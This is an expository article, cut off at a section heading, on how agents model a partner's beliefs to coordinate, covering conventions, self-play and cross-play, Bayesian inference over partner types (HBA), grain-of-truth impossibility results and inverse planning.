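# Modelling a partner's beliefs in order to coordinate: theory of mind, pragmatic reasoning and their computational limits

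## Coordination, conventions and what there is to know about a partner

Coordination is the problem of choosing actions that fit with somebody else's. Drivers face it at junctions, and so does a speaker looking for a word that a particular listener will understand. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists study the case in which an agent has to work with a partner, human or artificial, but controls only its own behaviour.

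One approach is belief modelling, in which the agent keeps an explicit probability distribution over the partner's goals, beliefs or way of acting, and updates it as the partner acts. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, supplies one set of tools for this. Psychologists study the same ability in people and call it theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, goals and intentions to others to explain and predict what they do. The Rational Speech Act framework applies the idea to language, with listeners who reason about how speakers choose words and speakers who reason about how listeners interpret them. In each case, there is more to model when the partner is more complicated, and the computation required can become the main obstacle.

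### Why knowing the rules is not enough

In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, so nobody gains by deceiving or outdoing anybody else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), A and B want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's. They like both equally and cannot talk beforehand. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not.

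| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1 | 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0 | 1 |

Meeting at Luigi's and meeting at Fabio's are both Nash equilibria, combinations of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. A and B can both know this table, and know that the other knows it, and still have no reason to prefer one restaurant. Swapping the two names leaves the table unchanged, so any argument for Luigi's is also an argument for Fabio's. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of equilibrium selection (1988), the leading attempt to settle such cases by reason alone, has each player choose at random with equal probability, so A and B meet half the time.

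In a cooperative game, if partners follow different good solutions, the combination may be worth nothing. Chess and two-player poker do not have this difficulty, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Such a game may have several equilibria, but a player can pick any of them regardless of which one the opponent picked. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is why a program can compute an equilibrium on its own and rely on it.

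Sometimes the payoffs do break the tie. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score a point if they pull the same one. With ten identical levers they can only guess, and the expected score is 0.1. If the prize on one lever is cut to 0.9, that lever becomes the only one a stranger can single out, so two careful players both pull it and earn 0.9, against an expected score of about 0.11 for guessing among the other nine. Two players who could practise together would instead settle on one of those nine and earn the full point.

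People often manage without such help. The economist Thomas Schelling asked subjects where and when they would meet a friend in New York City if they could not communicate, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling's term for an option that stands out in this way was a focal point. The philosopher David Lewis built on that work in his book *Convention* (1969), which treats a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Lewis's full definition concerns a regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation. It is a convention if:

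- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- everyone would likewise prefer that all conform to some incompatible alternative, provided that at least all but one conformed to that.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Driving on the right fits the definition. It is arbitrary in the sense of the last clause, because driving on the left would have served as well.

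Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of this. Tyler Burge, for example, imagines an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. He argues that its members follow conventions of speech without knowing that any alternative exists. The objection also matters for machines, since two programs that learned to play together may coordinate perfectly without representing anything about each other's knowledge. A simpler definition is enough for them, in which a convention is the way of coordinating that partners happen to have settled on from several that would work equally well. Behaviour is rule-dependent if the task requires it whoever the partner is. Going to Luigi's, for example, would become rule-dependent if Fabio's burned down.

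Focal points are an unreliable basis for coordination between separately built machines. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob guesses which it is, earning both of them 10 if he is right and losing them 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal for free with a light, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also bail out for a small reward. The light allows two codes, and strangers have no way to agree on one, so the sensible choice for Alice is to remove the wall, which guarantees a net gain of 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used "light on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to mean dog and called that the natural convention.

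The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, although it had no stable code to share with its copy. Results for newer models are mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often when they reason for longer. The models may reason badly about how Bob will interpret the light, or they may fail to notice that no convention exists. Hayler and colleagues note that the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

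### Policies, histories and Bayes' rule

If the rules leave the choice open, an agent has to find out something about its partner. The terms that describe what it must find out come from game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and reward.

An agent's history is everything it has seen and done so far in an interaction. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write it as a sequence (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a an action. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet, by assigning an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every possible history. Someone who has watched B go to Luigi's on ten Mondays has seen what B's policy produces for only ten histories, and doesn't know for certain what B would do on a Tuesday, or after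 being stood up.

A best response is the policy that achieves the highest reward given the partner's policy. If B always goes to Luigi's, A's best response is to go there too; if B alternates, A should alternate in step. Once an agent knows its partner's policy, it can treat the partner as a predictable part of the environment and solve an ordinary planning problem, though that problem may still be hard.

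When the policy is unknown, Bayes' rule says how to revise an opinion about it. Take each candidate policy, multiply the probability it had before by the probability with which it would have produced what the partner just did, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

P(policy | history) = P(history | policy) × P(policy) ÷ P(history)

Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B always goes to Luigi's and that B tosses a coin every evening to decide whether to go there. B then turns up at Luigi's. This was certain under the first policy and had a probability of 1/2 under the second, so multiplying each by its prior probability of 1/2 gives 1/2 and 1/4. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives the "always Luigi's" policy a probability of 2/3, and a second evening at Luigi's raises it to 4/5. A can then choose the action with the highest average reward over the candidate policies, each weighted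 by its current probability.

### A signalling game with four numbers

The dinner-for-two example is too simple to show where modelling a partner starts to take a lot of computation. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly larger game to motivate a method that picks a prepared response to suit each partner. The game has 16 rounds, each of which goes as follows.

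1. Alice sees a random number from 1 to 4, which Bob does not see.
2. Alice takes one of four actions, A, B, C or D, or bails out, which ends the round with a reward of 0.
3. Bob sees Alice's action. He either guesses the number, for a reward of 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or bails out for 0.
4. Bob learns the true number.

The actions have no meaning of their own, so Alice and Bob need a code. The useful codes give each number its own action. With four numbers and four actions, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such codes. If Bob knows which one Alice uses, the pair earns 1 in every round and 16 in the whole game. This is true of all 24, and the rules give no reason to prefer one over another.

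Because Bob can bail out, whether he should guess depends on how confident he is. A guess that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is more than one half. At the start Bob has a one in four chance of guessing right, so a guess loses half a point on average and he does better to bail out. But each round in which Alice signals shows him which action goes with one of the numbers.

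### Self-play and cross-play

The usual way to train cooperative agents is self-play, in which agents learn by playing with each other. Self-play also refers to the score they reach with their training partners. Cross-play is the score agents reach when paired with agents from separate training runs. For two pairs, it is the average of two scores, one from matching the first player of one pair with the second player of the other, and one from the reverse. With many pairs, the scores form a square table with self-play on the diagonal and cross-play everywhere else. A large gap between the average self-play and cross-play scores means that the agents rely on conventions specific to their own training run.

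The signalling game shows how large the gap can be. One of the pairs that Ni and colleagues describe sends 1, 2, 3 and 4 as A, B, C and D, and another sends them as A, C, B and D. If the first pair's Bob plays with the second pair's Alice and keeps to his old code, he is right about 1 and 4, wrong about 2 and 3, and scores 0 on average. Two codes drawn at random agree on fewer numbers, only one in four on average, so a Bob who never adapts can expect −8 over the game. Self-play gave 16, and bailing out every time would have given 0.

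Most experiments on the subject use one of two richer games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted one of them, Overcooked, from a video game. Two cooks share a small grid-shaped kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, and both receive 20 points. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them. Both cooks see the whole kitchen in this version, so a player only has to infer what the partner intends to do, such as whether they will fetch an onion or a dish and which way round the counter they will go. *OvercookedV2*, by Gessler and colleagues (2025), limits how far each cook can see and gives them different information. In one of its kitchens, only one cook knows the recipe, and the other has to work it out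 from the ingredients the first one carries.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the players try to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each colour, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint points out all of another player's cards of one colour or one rank. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, which discarding can restore. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play. Players therefore have to infer their own cards from the reason behind a hint. If a partner points out a single red card when the red stack needs a 1, that card is probably the red 1, since there was little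 other reason to mention it.

Agents trained by self-play also develop arbitrary conventions. Hu and colleagues observed one agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run read the same hint as "play your second card". Agents trained with the self-play method they tested averaged 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with unfamiliar ones. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) have since nearly closed that gap. In *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, they report two-player scores of 24.47 in cross-play and 24.48 in self-play. They rewarded randomness during training, which discourages arbitrary codes, and used no explicit model of any individual partner, so a high cross-play score does not prove that an agent models its partner.

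Success in Hanabi does not reliably carry over to other games either. In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) tested the leading methods on Yōkai, a cooperative game in which players group face-down cards by colour. The cards move, and hints can mislead. In the simplest two-player version, the best average score was 7.5 in self-play and 4.8 in cross-play. Five human players averaged 5.7 without the memory aid that the programs had.

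A weakness of cross-play as a test is that the "strangers" usually come from the same code, run several times with different random numbers. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters using eleven variants of one training program in Yōkai. Agents scored 4.89 with strangers from the same variant and 4.85 with strangers from other variants, which supports the usual practice of drawing strangers from the same code, at least for that game and training method.

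### The claim that modelling a partner is intractable

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, propose that agents should learn the rules of a task separately from the conventions of a partner. They argue partly that the alternatives try to model everything about a partner's state and policy. They write that such "belief modeling approaches very quickly become computationally intractable", and they say the same of game theory, theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning about language. They give no derivation with this claim, and "intractable" could refer to several different computational demands.

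**Hypotheses to store.** An agent that keeps a probability for every policy its partner might follow needs memory for each one. The signalling game has only 24 codes, which are easy to list. But if Alice can also change her code depending on what happened in earlier rounds, the list becomes enormously longer.

**Computation per decision.** Even a short list of candidates can be slow to use. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent must work out what each candidate would have done, and if the candidates are themselves planners, that may mean solving a planning problem for each one. Choosing a good reply takes further computation. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the computation it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n² or n³.

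**Observations needed.** Even with unlimited memory and an infinitely fast computer, Bob would not know Alice's code in the first round. If he is certain that it is one of the 24, he must still see her actions for three different numbers before he can be sure of all four. Bard and colleagues allowed for this need in their proposed test of play with unfamiliar Hanabi teams, where an agent first watches ten games that its future teammates play among themselves. A shortage of observations is not intractability in the computer scientist's sense. It also affects the proposed alternative, since an agent that learns conventions separately from rules must still see enough of a new partner's play to learn that partner's conventions.

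## Bayesian inference over a list of possible partner strategies

An agent that applies Bayes' rule to a partner needs a list of policies the partner might be following. Game theorists call each candidate policy a type, a term from John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s on games whose players lack some information about each other. Harsanyi assumed that all players know which types are possible and how common each one is. Someone building a robot to work with strangers has to guess both.

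*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2013) turned the idea into an algorithm for a single agent, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). "Ad hoc" means that the partners have agreed on nothing in advance. "Bellman" refers to the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose equation the algorithm uses to plan ahead.

### Updating beliefs and choosing an action

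A type can be any program that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each action the partner might take next. "Always go to Luigi's" is a type, and so is a program that learns from what the agent does. An expert can write the types, or a computer can generate them from the rules of the game or from records of earlier play. The agent also needs a prior, the probability it gives each type before the partner acts.

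Write θ for a type, Hₜ for the history after t rounds, bₜ for the partner's action in the round that follows, and π(b | H, θ) for the probability with which type θ takes action b after history H. The agent's belief in θ after t rounds is its prior times the probability of everything the partner did:

P(θ | Hₜ) = P(θ) × π(b₀ | H₀, θ) × π(b₁ | H₁, θ) × … × π(bₜ₋₁ | Hₜ₋₁, θ) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the same product over every type on the list.

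The agent then works out the value of each of its own actions a and takes the best one:

V(a | H) = Σ_θ P(θ | H) × Σ_b π(b | H, θ) × [r(a, b) + γ × V_next(H, a, b)]

r(a, b) is the immediate reward if the agent does a and the partner does b. V_next is the value of the agent's best action in the following round, once the history includes a and b. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. In a game such as Overcooked, where actions change the kitchen, the formula also averages over the states that could come next.

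The calculation is easy if A looks only one round ahead. After one evening in the dinner game, A gave a probability of 2/3 to "B always goes to Luigi's" and 1/3 to "B tosses a coin". Going to Luigi's is therefore worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, and going to Fabio's is worth 1/6. Looking further ahead takes more work, because V appears on both sides of the equation and the agent has to follow every possible continuation. If both players have two actions, each round has four possible outcomes, and ten rounds have more than a million possible sequences of outcomes. In practice, programs stop at a fixed depth or sample some of the continuations.

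The original algorithm kept the agent's current beliefs fixed while it imagined the future. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, instead update the beliefs along each imagined branch. This lets the agent recognise that an action would reveal something about its partner, and take that action even if it brings a lower reward at first.

### Learning Alice's code

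In the signalling game of the previous section, Bob's list consists of the 24 codes that give each number its own action, and his prior for each is 1/24. Suppose Alice plays C in the first round and the number is 2. Only 6 codes assign C to 2, because there are 3 × 2 × 1 ways to assign the other three actions to the other three numbers. Alice's action had probability 1 under those 6 codes and 0 under the other 18, so Bob's posterior for each of the 6 is 1/6. Once he has seen the action for a second number, 2 codes remain, and a third number leaves 1.

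| Different numbers Bob has seen | Codes left | Chance of guessing an unfamiliar action correctly | Bob's best reply to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 1/4 | Bail out |
| 1 | 6 | 1/3 | Bail out |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | Guess or bail out |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Guess |

Numbers can repeat, so Bob needs 4⅓ rounds on average to see three different ones. He earns points on repeats because he recognises the action. His expected score is zero only in the rounds when the first, second and third new numbers appear, so he averages about 13 points over the 16 rounds, about 3 fewer than if he had known the code from the start. He doesn't have to plan ahead, because his guesses affect neither the next number nor Alice's code.

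If Alice slips once, this version of Bob permanently rules out her true code. A few slips can eliminate every code on the list, and then the formula divides zero by zero. A more careful Bob assumes that Alice follows her code with probability 0.91 and takes each of the other three actions with probability 0.03. When she plays C for the number 2, the 6 consistent codes have a total weight of 6 × 0.91 = 5.46 and the 18 others have 18 × 0.03 = 0.54. All 24 priors are equal, so they cancel, and the consistent codes together receive 5.46 ÷ 6 = 0.91 of the posterior.

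If Alice plays C again in the next round, Bob puts the chance that the number is 2 at about 0.83. Guessing then earns about 0.66 on average. If the number is 2, the share of the 6 consistent codes rises to 0.997. A single slip by Alice at that point would only lower this share, and further rounds would restore it.

Noise of this kind does not help much if the partner changes policy, because multiplying probabilities gives old evidence the same weight as evidence from the last round. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore also tried adding the probabilities and giving recent rounds more weight. But adding can leave doubt about a partner who never changes. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the list contains "always A" and "A or B with equal probability". Multiplying leads to certainty that the partner is the first type, but adding gives the two types probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 however long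 the game goes on.

### Experiments with people, and the effect of the prior

HBA met human partners at the Royal Society's summer exhibition in 2012, where 427 visitors played 20-round matches on a laptop. Each visitor played one match against HBA and one against a program that estimated how often people took each action. They could choose between two games:

- 186 people played the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.
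- 241 people played rock-paper-scissors.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy gave HBA a short list of handwritten types for each game. One was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

HBA earned about as much as its rivals on average. However, in over 28% of its prisoner's dilemma games, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the rival program. HBA also had a higher winning rate in rock-paper-scissors, at 53.71% against the rival's 43.98%. The types let HBA predict reactions it had not yet seen, whereas the other programs needed examples of each situation.

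HBA estimated that visitors switched type every 2.46 rounds in rock-paper-scissors. This estimate depends on the list of types, because a person following one complicated strategy missing from the list would also appear to keep switching. Neither game is a common-payoff game, so the experiment tests how well HBA infers people's strategies more than how well it settles on a convention with them.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*, tested whether the prior matters or evidence soon outweighs it. They used 78 games in which two players have two actions each. The players have the same favourite outcome in 21 of the games and different ones in the other 57. HBA's list always contained the partner's true type and nine random types. Some partners were randomly generated programs, which played for 100 rounds.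 Others were learners that responded to HBA's past behaviour over 10,000 rounds.

HBA often identified the right type within 3 to 5 rounds, and usually within 20. But the choice among ten priors affected its payoffs long afterwards, because its first few actions had already influenced the partner's behaviour. A prior that favoured types from which HBA could earn a lot consistently raised HBA's own payoff. A prior that favoured types that would themselves earn a lot raised the partner's payoff and the two players' combined payoff. Merely concentrating the prior on a random half of the list had no consistent effect.

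Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the prior's effect and sometimes increased it. With a deep enough search, HBA could detect a bad start and steer the partner towards a better outcome. A moderately deep search sometimes increased the effect because it revealed later differences between types that a short search would have missed, which allowed the prior to influence the first move.

A prior can therefore help to create a convention as well as predict one. If A starts out believing that B prefers Luigi's, A goes to Luigi's, and B will follow if B adapts to A's choices. A's belief can help them coordinate even if it was wrong at the start.

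### When the true type is missing

If the partner keeps to one type, and that type is on the list with a prior above zero, HBA's predictions of future play eventually become accurate. Albrecht and colleagues derive this from a theorem about repeated games by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. But the agent can sometimes predict accurately without knowing the partner's type. Suppose a partner cooperates as long as the agent does, and after a defection turns hostile for good with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5. An agent that never defects will predict this partner perfectly without learning which probability is right.

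That guarantee doesn't hold if the true type is missing from the list, but a rough list can still be useful. In Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's hardest simulation, three players collected eight items of food on a 10 × 10 grid. Every player and item had a level, and players next to an item could pick it up only if their combined levels at least matched the item's. HBA's list contained four rules of thumb, such as "go to the nearest food", for partners who could see the whole grid. Its actual partners either saw only part of the grid or were learning programs, and each had a 20% chance of being "defective", which meant it switched type at random every 10 to 30 steps.

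Over 1,000 games, HBA with the multiplied posterior earned more than twice as much per step as three learning algorithms that had no list of possible partner types, and the version that gave recent rounds more weight earned more than three times as much. HBA completed about 83% of its games, while the other algorithms completed 73% to 75%. Six people who played the same games completed all of them and earned more per step than a version of HBA that knew the true types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to people planning better.

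A small error in a type can also be worse than a large one. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner who alternates left, right, left, right, and an agent that must choose the same side as the partner once to finish its task. If the agent's types are "always right" and "left, right, right" repeated, both are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" in the second round, so the agent succeeds by then. If its only type is "right, left, right, left", which has the correct pattern but starts on the wrong side, the agent picks the wrong side every time and always expects the next attempt to work.

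The posterior doesn't show whether any type on the list fits the partner well, because it only compares the types with each other. A posterior of 0.99 means that one type fits far better than the rest, but that type may still fit badly. Albrecht and colleagues propose a separate statistical test for this. The agent generates the actions a type would have produced in the same history, scores how well both the generated actions and the partner's real actions fit that type, and rejects the type if the real actions look too unusual.

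With randomly generated behaviours, the test was right almost 100% of the time for most scoring rules. It was much less reliable at rejecting wrong types when partners reacted to the agent, because the agent's actions often didn't lead to situations where the wrong type and the true one would behave differently. Detection improved when the agent acted at random, but doing so with a real partner could disrupt coordination.

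### When the partner is learning too

So far, we could specify the partner's policy, however complicated, without knowing the agent's. If the partner also keeps a list of possible agent types and uses it to plan, its policy depends on its beliefs about the agent. The agent's list must then include policies for partners that keep such lists themselves.

Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that this can work when players repeat a game indefinitely, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the best policy given those beliefs. They assumed that every player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the policies the others are really using, a condition theorists call a "grain of truth". Under this assumption, with probability 1, all the players learn to predict future play. Each then makes the best reply to nearly correct predictions, so their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

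This condition is hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small list that meets it for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy on the list cooperates until a fixed round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for ever. One of them has no fixed round, so it stops cooperating only if the other player defects. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies the other is using, the best reply is also on the list. Adding tit-for-tat breaks this property, because the best reply may then be missing from the longer list.

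The same thing happens in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other is tossing a coin with some unknown bias. Unless the estimated bias makes heads and tails equally good, each player's best reply is to choose one side for certain, so both are wrong about how the other is playing.

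Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that this is a common problem. In many infinitely repeated games, if players' beliefs are diverse enough, each one's best reply is a policy that the other was certain they would not use. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result by showing that, in a large class of games, beliefs cannot have all three of these properties:

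- players learn to predict play whenever both use policies that the other considers possible;
- the sets of policies they consider possible are sufficiently rich;
- those sets include at least one best reply by the other player.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, give a different argument that makes no assumptions about the players' priors or even about whether they use Bayes' rule. They take matching pennies, in which player A wants the coins to match and player B does not, and replace the money with prizes such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, so that neither player knows exactly how much the other values winning.

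1. A predicts that B will show tails, and therefore shows tails.
2. If B is good at predicting A, B foresees this and shows heads.
3. A's prediction was wrong.

Any other pair of firm predictions fails in the same way. For both players to predict well, at least one of them must choose at random, and a perfectly rational player does so only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. Whether they are depends on the player's forecast and on how much the player values the prizes. A finite history allows only finitely many forecasts, while the values come from a continuous range, so the chance of an exact tie is zero.

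This simple version assumes that players care only about the current round, but Foster and Young's full proof also covers players who plan ahead. For almost every draw of the payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts does not shrink to zero. This failure may not be visible in the long-run frequencies of heads and tails, which can still approach those of an equilibrium. The proof depends on players being perfectly rational. If they are only slightly more likely to choose an action that is slightly better, suitable priors can lead them to an approximate equilibrium in any infinitely repeated game.

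### Reflective oracles

The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of policies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. This is hard with ordinary programs because each player has to predict a program that is predicting them. For example, a program could work out what it is about to do and then do the opposite, so no prediction of it could be correct.

Leike and colleagues avoid this paradox with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. Given a program, an input and a number p, the oracle reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may also query the oracle. If the true probability is above or below p, the oracle's answer must be correct, but if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle to find out whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite. The oracle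 returns each answer with probability 1/2, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and both answers are acceptable.

With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues construct a set that contains every policy a computer could carry out and the best replies to a very wide range of priors over the set. If the players know the rules of the game, each can have a grain of truth about the others. If they also have to learn the rules, best replies to beliefs may not be enough, because an agent that believes an action could do permanent damage may avoid it forever and never discover that it is safe. Thompson sampling solves this problem by having the agent pick one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. When all the agents do this, their play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

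No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. However, Leike and colleagues prove that one such oracle is limit-computable, which means an algorithm can produce a series of answers that get arbitrarily close to the oracle's. The algorithm doesn't indicate when an answer is close enough, so it is not a practical way to model a partner. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, published in 2025 by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor, extends this work. Its set of strategies is also limit-computable and covers games that include those whose rules the players have to learn.

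### Do the impossibility results apply to partners with a common payoff?

Foster and Young's main theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, after small random changes to the payoffs. It also requires every equilibrium to give every action a positive probability. The dinner game meets neither condition, and the feedback loop stops at its second step. If A predicts that B will go to Luigi's and goes there too, and B foresees this, B also goes to Luigi's and A's prediction comes true.

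Foster and Young also give a corollary for all finite games, in which at least one player fails to learn with positive probability. In this corollary, each payoff changes by a separate random amount with no upper limit, so a cooperative game has some chance of becoming one like matching pennies. The corollary therefore does not show that learning fails when the players' payoffs stay identical.

Nachbar's theorem applies to coordination games. The main exceptions are games with an action that is never worse than the alternatives, and neither restaurant is such an action. However, Norman (2022) shows that convergence requires only that players can learn optimal play, not every policy they consider possible. Beliefs can meet this weaker requirement in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

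Two learners with a common payoff can still fail to coordinate. Suppose A and B want to meet but go to different restaurants on the first evening, and then both follow the same deterministic learning rule, which treats the two restaurants alike. B's history is always the same as A's with the restaurants' names swapped, so B always chooses the restaurant that A does not, and they never meet, however sophisticated the rule is. They can avoid this by sometimes choosing at random or by following different rules.

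Partners can also reach an equilibrium that earns them less than they could get. In the signalling game, Alice could play A whatever the number is, and Bob could always bail out. This is a Nash equilibrium, because Bob can't gain by guessing when Alice's action carries no information about the number, and Alice can't gain by using a code that Bob ignores. They predict each other perfectly but earn 0, whereas they would earn 16 with any shared code.

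## Inferring a partner's goals and beliefs from its actions

Inverse planning replaces HBA's list of complete policies with a list of goals and beliefs the partner might have. The agent works out the policy for each entry by assuming the partner plans more or less rationally. If a cook who wants an onion would walk east and a cook who wants a dish would walk north, a step east is evidence that the cook wants an onion.

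In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed inverse planning as an account of how people understand each other. Planning means finding actions that achieve a goal, and an observer inverts this by looking for a goal that would have made the observed actions sensible.

### Working back from actions to goals

Write g for a goal, w for what the partner believes about the world, s for the situation and b, as before, for the partner's action. Bayes' rule then gives

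P(g, w | history) ∝ P(g, w) × P(b₀ | s₀, g, w) × P(b₁ | s₁, g, w) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The assumption of rationality supplies the probability of each action:

P(b | s, g, w) = exp(β × Q(b)) ÷ Σ_b′ exp(β × Q(b′))

Q(b) is the value of taking action b in situation s and then acting as well as possible, for a partner with goal g and beliefs w. The agent calculates Q(b) with a planning program. β sets how reliably the partner picks the best action. The partner acts at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large.

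Suppose a cook stands on an open floor. The dishes are four squares to the north, and the onions are three squares north and three east. The cook can step north, south, east or west, and the value of a step is minus the total length of the trip that begins with it. If the cook wants a dish, a trip that starts north takes 4 steps and any other takes 6. If the cook wants an onion, a trip that starts north or east takes 6 steps, and one that starts south or west takes 8. The observer thinks both goals are equally likely, sets β to 1, and sees the cook step north and then east.

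| Observed step | Its probability if the cook wants a dish | Its probability if the cook wants an onion | Probability afterwards that the cook wants a dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 |
| North | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| East | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

A step north lies on a shortest route to both places, but it still raises the probability that the cook is heading for the dishes, because a cook who wanted an onion could equally well have gone east. The second step would be a detour for a cook heading for the dishes, so the probability that the cook wants an onion rises to 0.74. With β = 3, the same two steps would raise it to 0.99.

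The observer stored only two goals and one number, but it can predict the cook's next step from any square. If somebody moves the counters, it can run the planner again in the new kitchen, whereas a handwritten policy might need rewriting. The observer also learned something useful after only two steps. Inverse planning therefore needs less storage and fewer observations, but more computation at each decision.

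### How people infer beliefs and desires

A partner may also act on a false belief. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a hungry student on a campus that a Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes visit. There are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it to look behind a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears in the scene.

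Baker and colleagues' model, Bayesian theory of mind, makes the same inference. It assumes that the student sees whatever is in the line of sight, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and then plans a route by weighing the enjoyment of each kind of food against a small penalty for every step. The model tests many combinations of preferences and initial beliefs and identifies those that would have made the observed walk likely.

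In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of 73 such walks. They rated how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly the student had believed at the start that each truck, or none, was in the far spot. In the second, 176 people saw only the student's path and had to work out where three food carts stood. They knew which carts the student preferred, and that either of the student's two favourites might be closed. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

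| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Same, but the student always knows where the food is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Same, but walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The cue model adds up features, such as movement towards a truck, using weights fitted to people's answers. It predicted beliefs about as well as the full model in the first experiment, so that result alone doesn't show that people reason about plans. But it did much worse on the other two measures, and it needed a new set of weights for the second experiment.

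The full model predicted people's answers about desires mostly by telling apart seven broad kinds of walk, such as going straight to the near truck or checking behind the building and coming back. Among walks of the same kind, its predictions about desires were almost unrelated to people's answers. Baker and colleagues also left out 5 of their original 78 walks because a rational student would not have taken them, so the experiment doesn't test how people interpret somebody who behaves irrationally.

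Inverse planning also works for less physical judgements. In *What people learn from punishment*, a model of this kind predicted how people changed their views of an act and of an authority's motives after seeing how the authority responded to the act. The changes depended on people's prior beliefs.

### Bayesian Delegation: who is doing what

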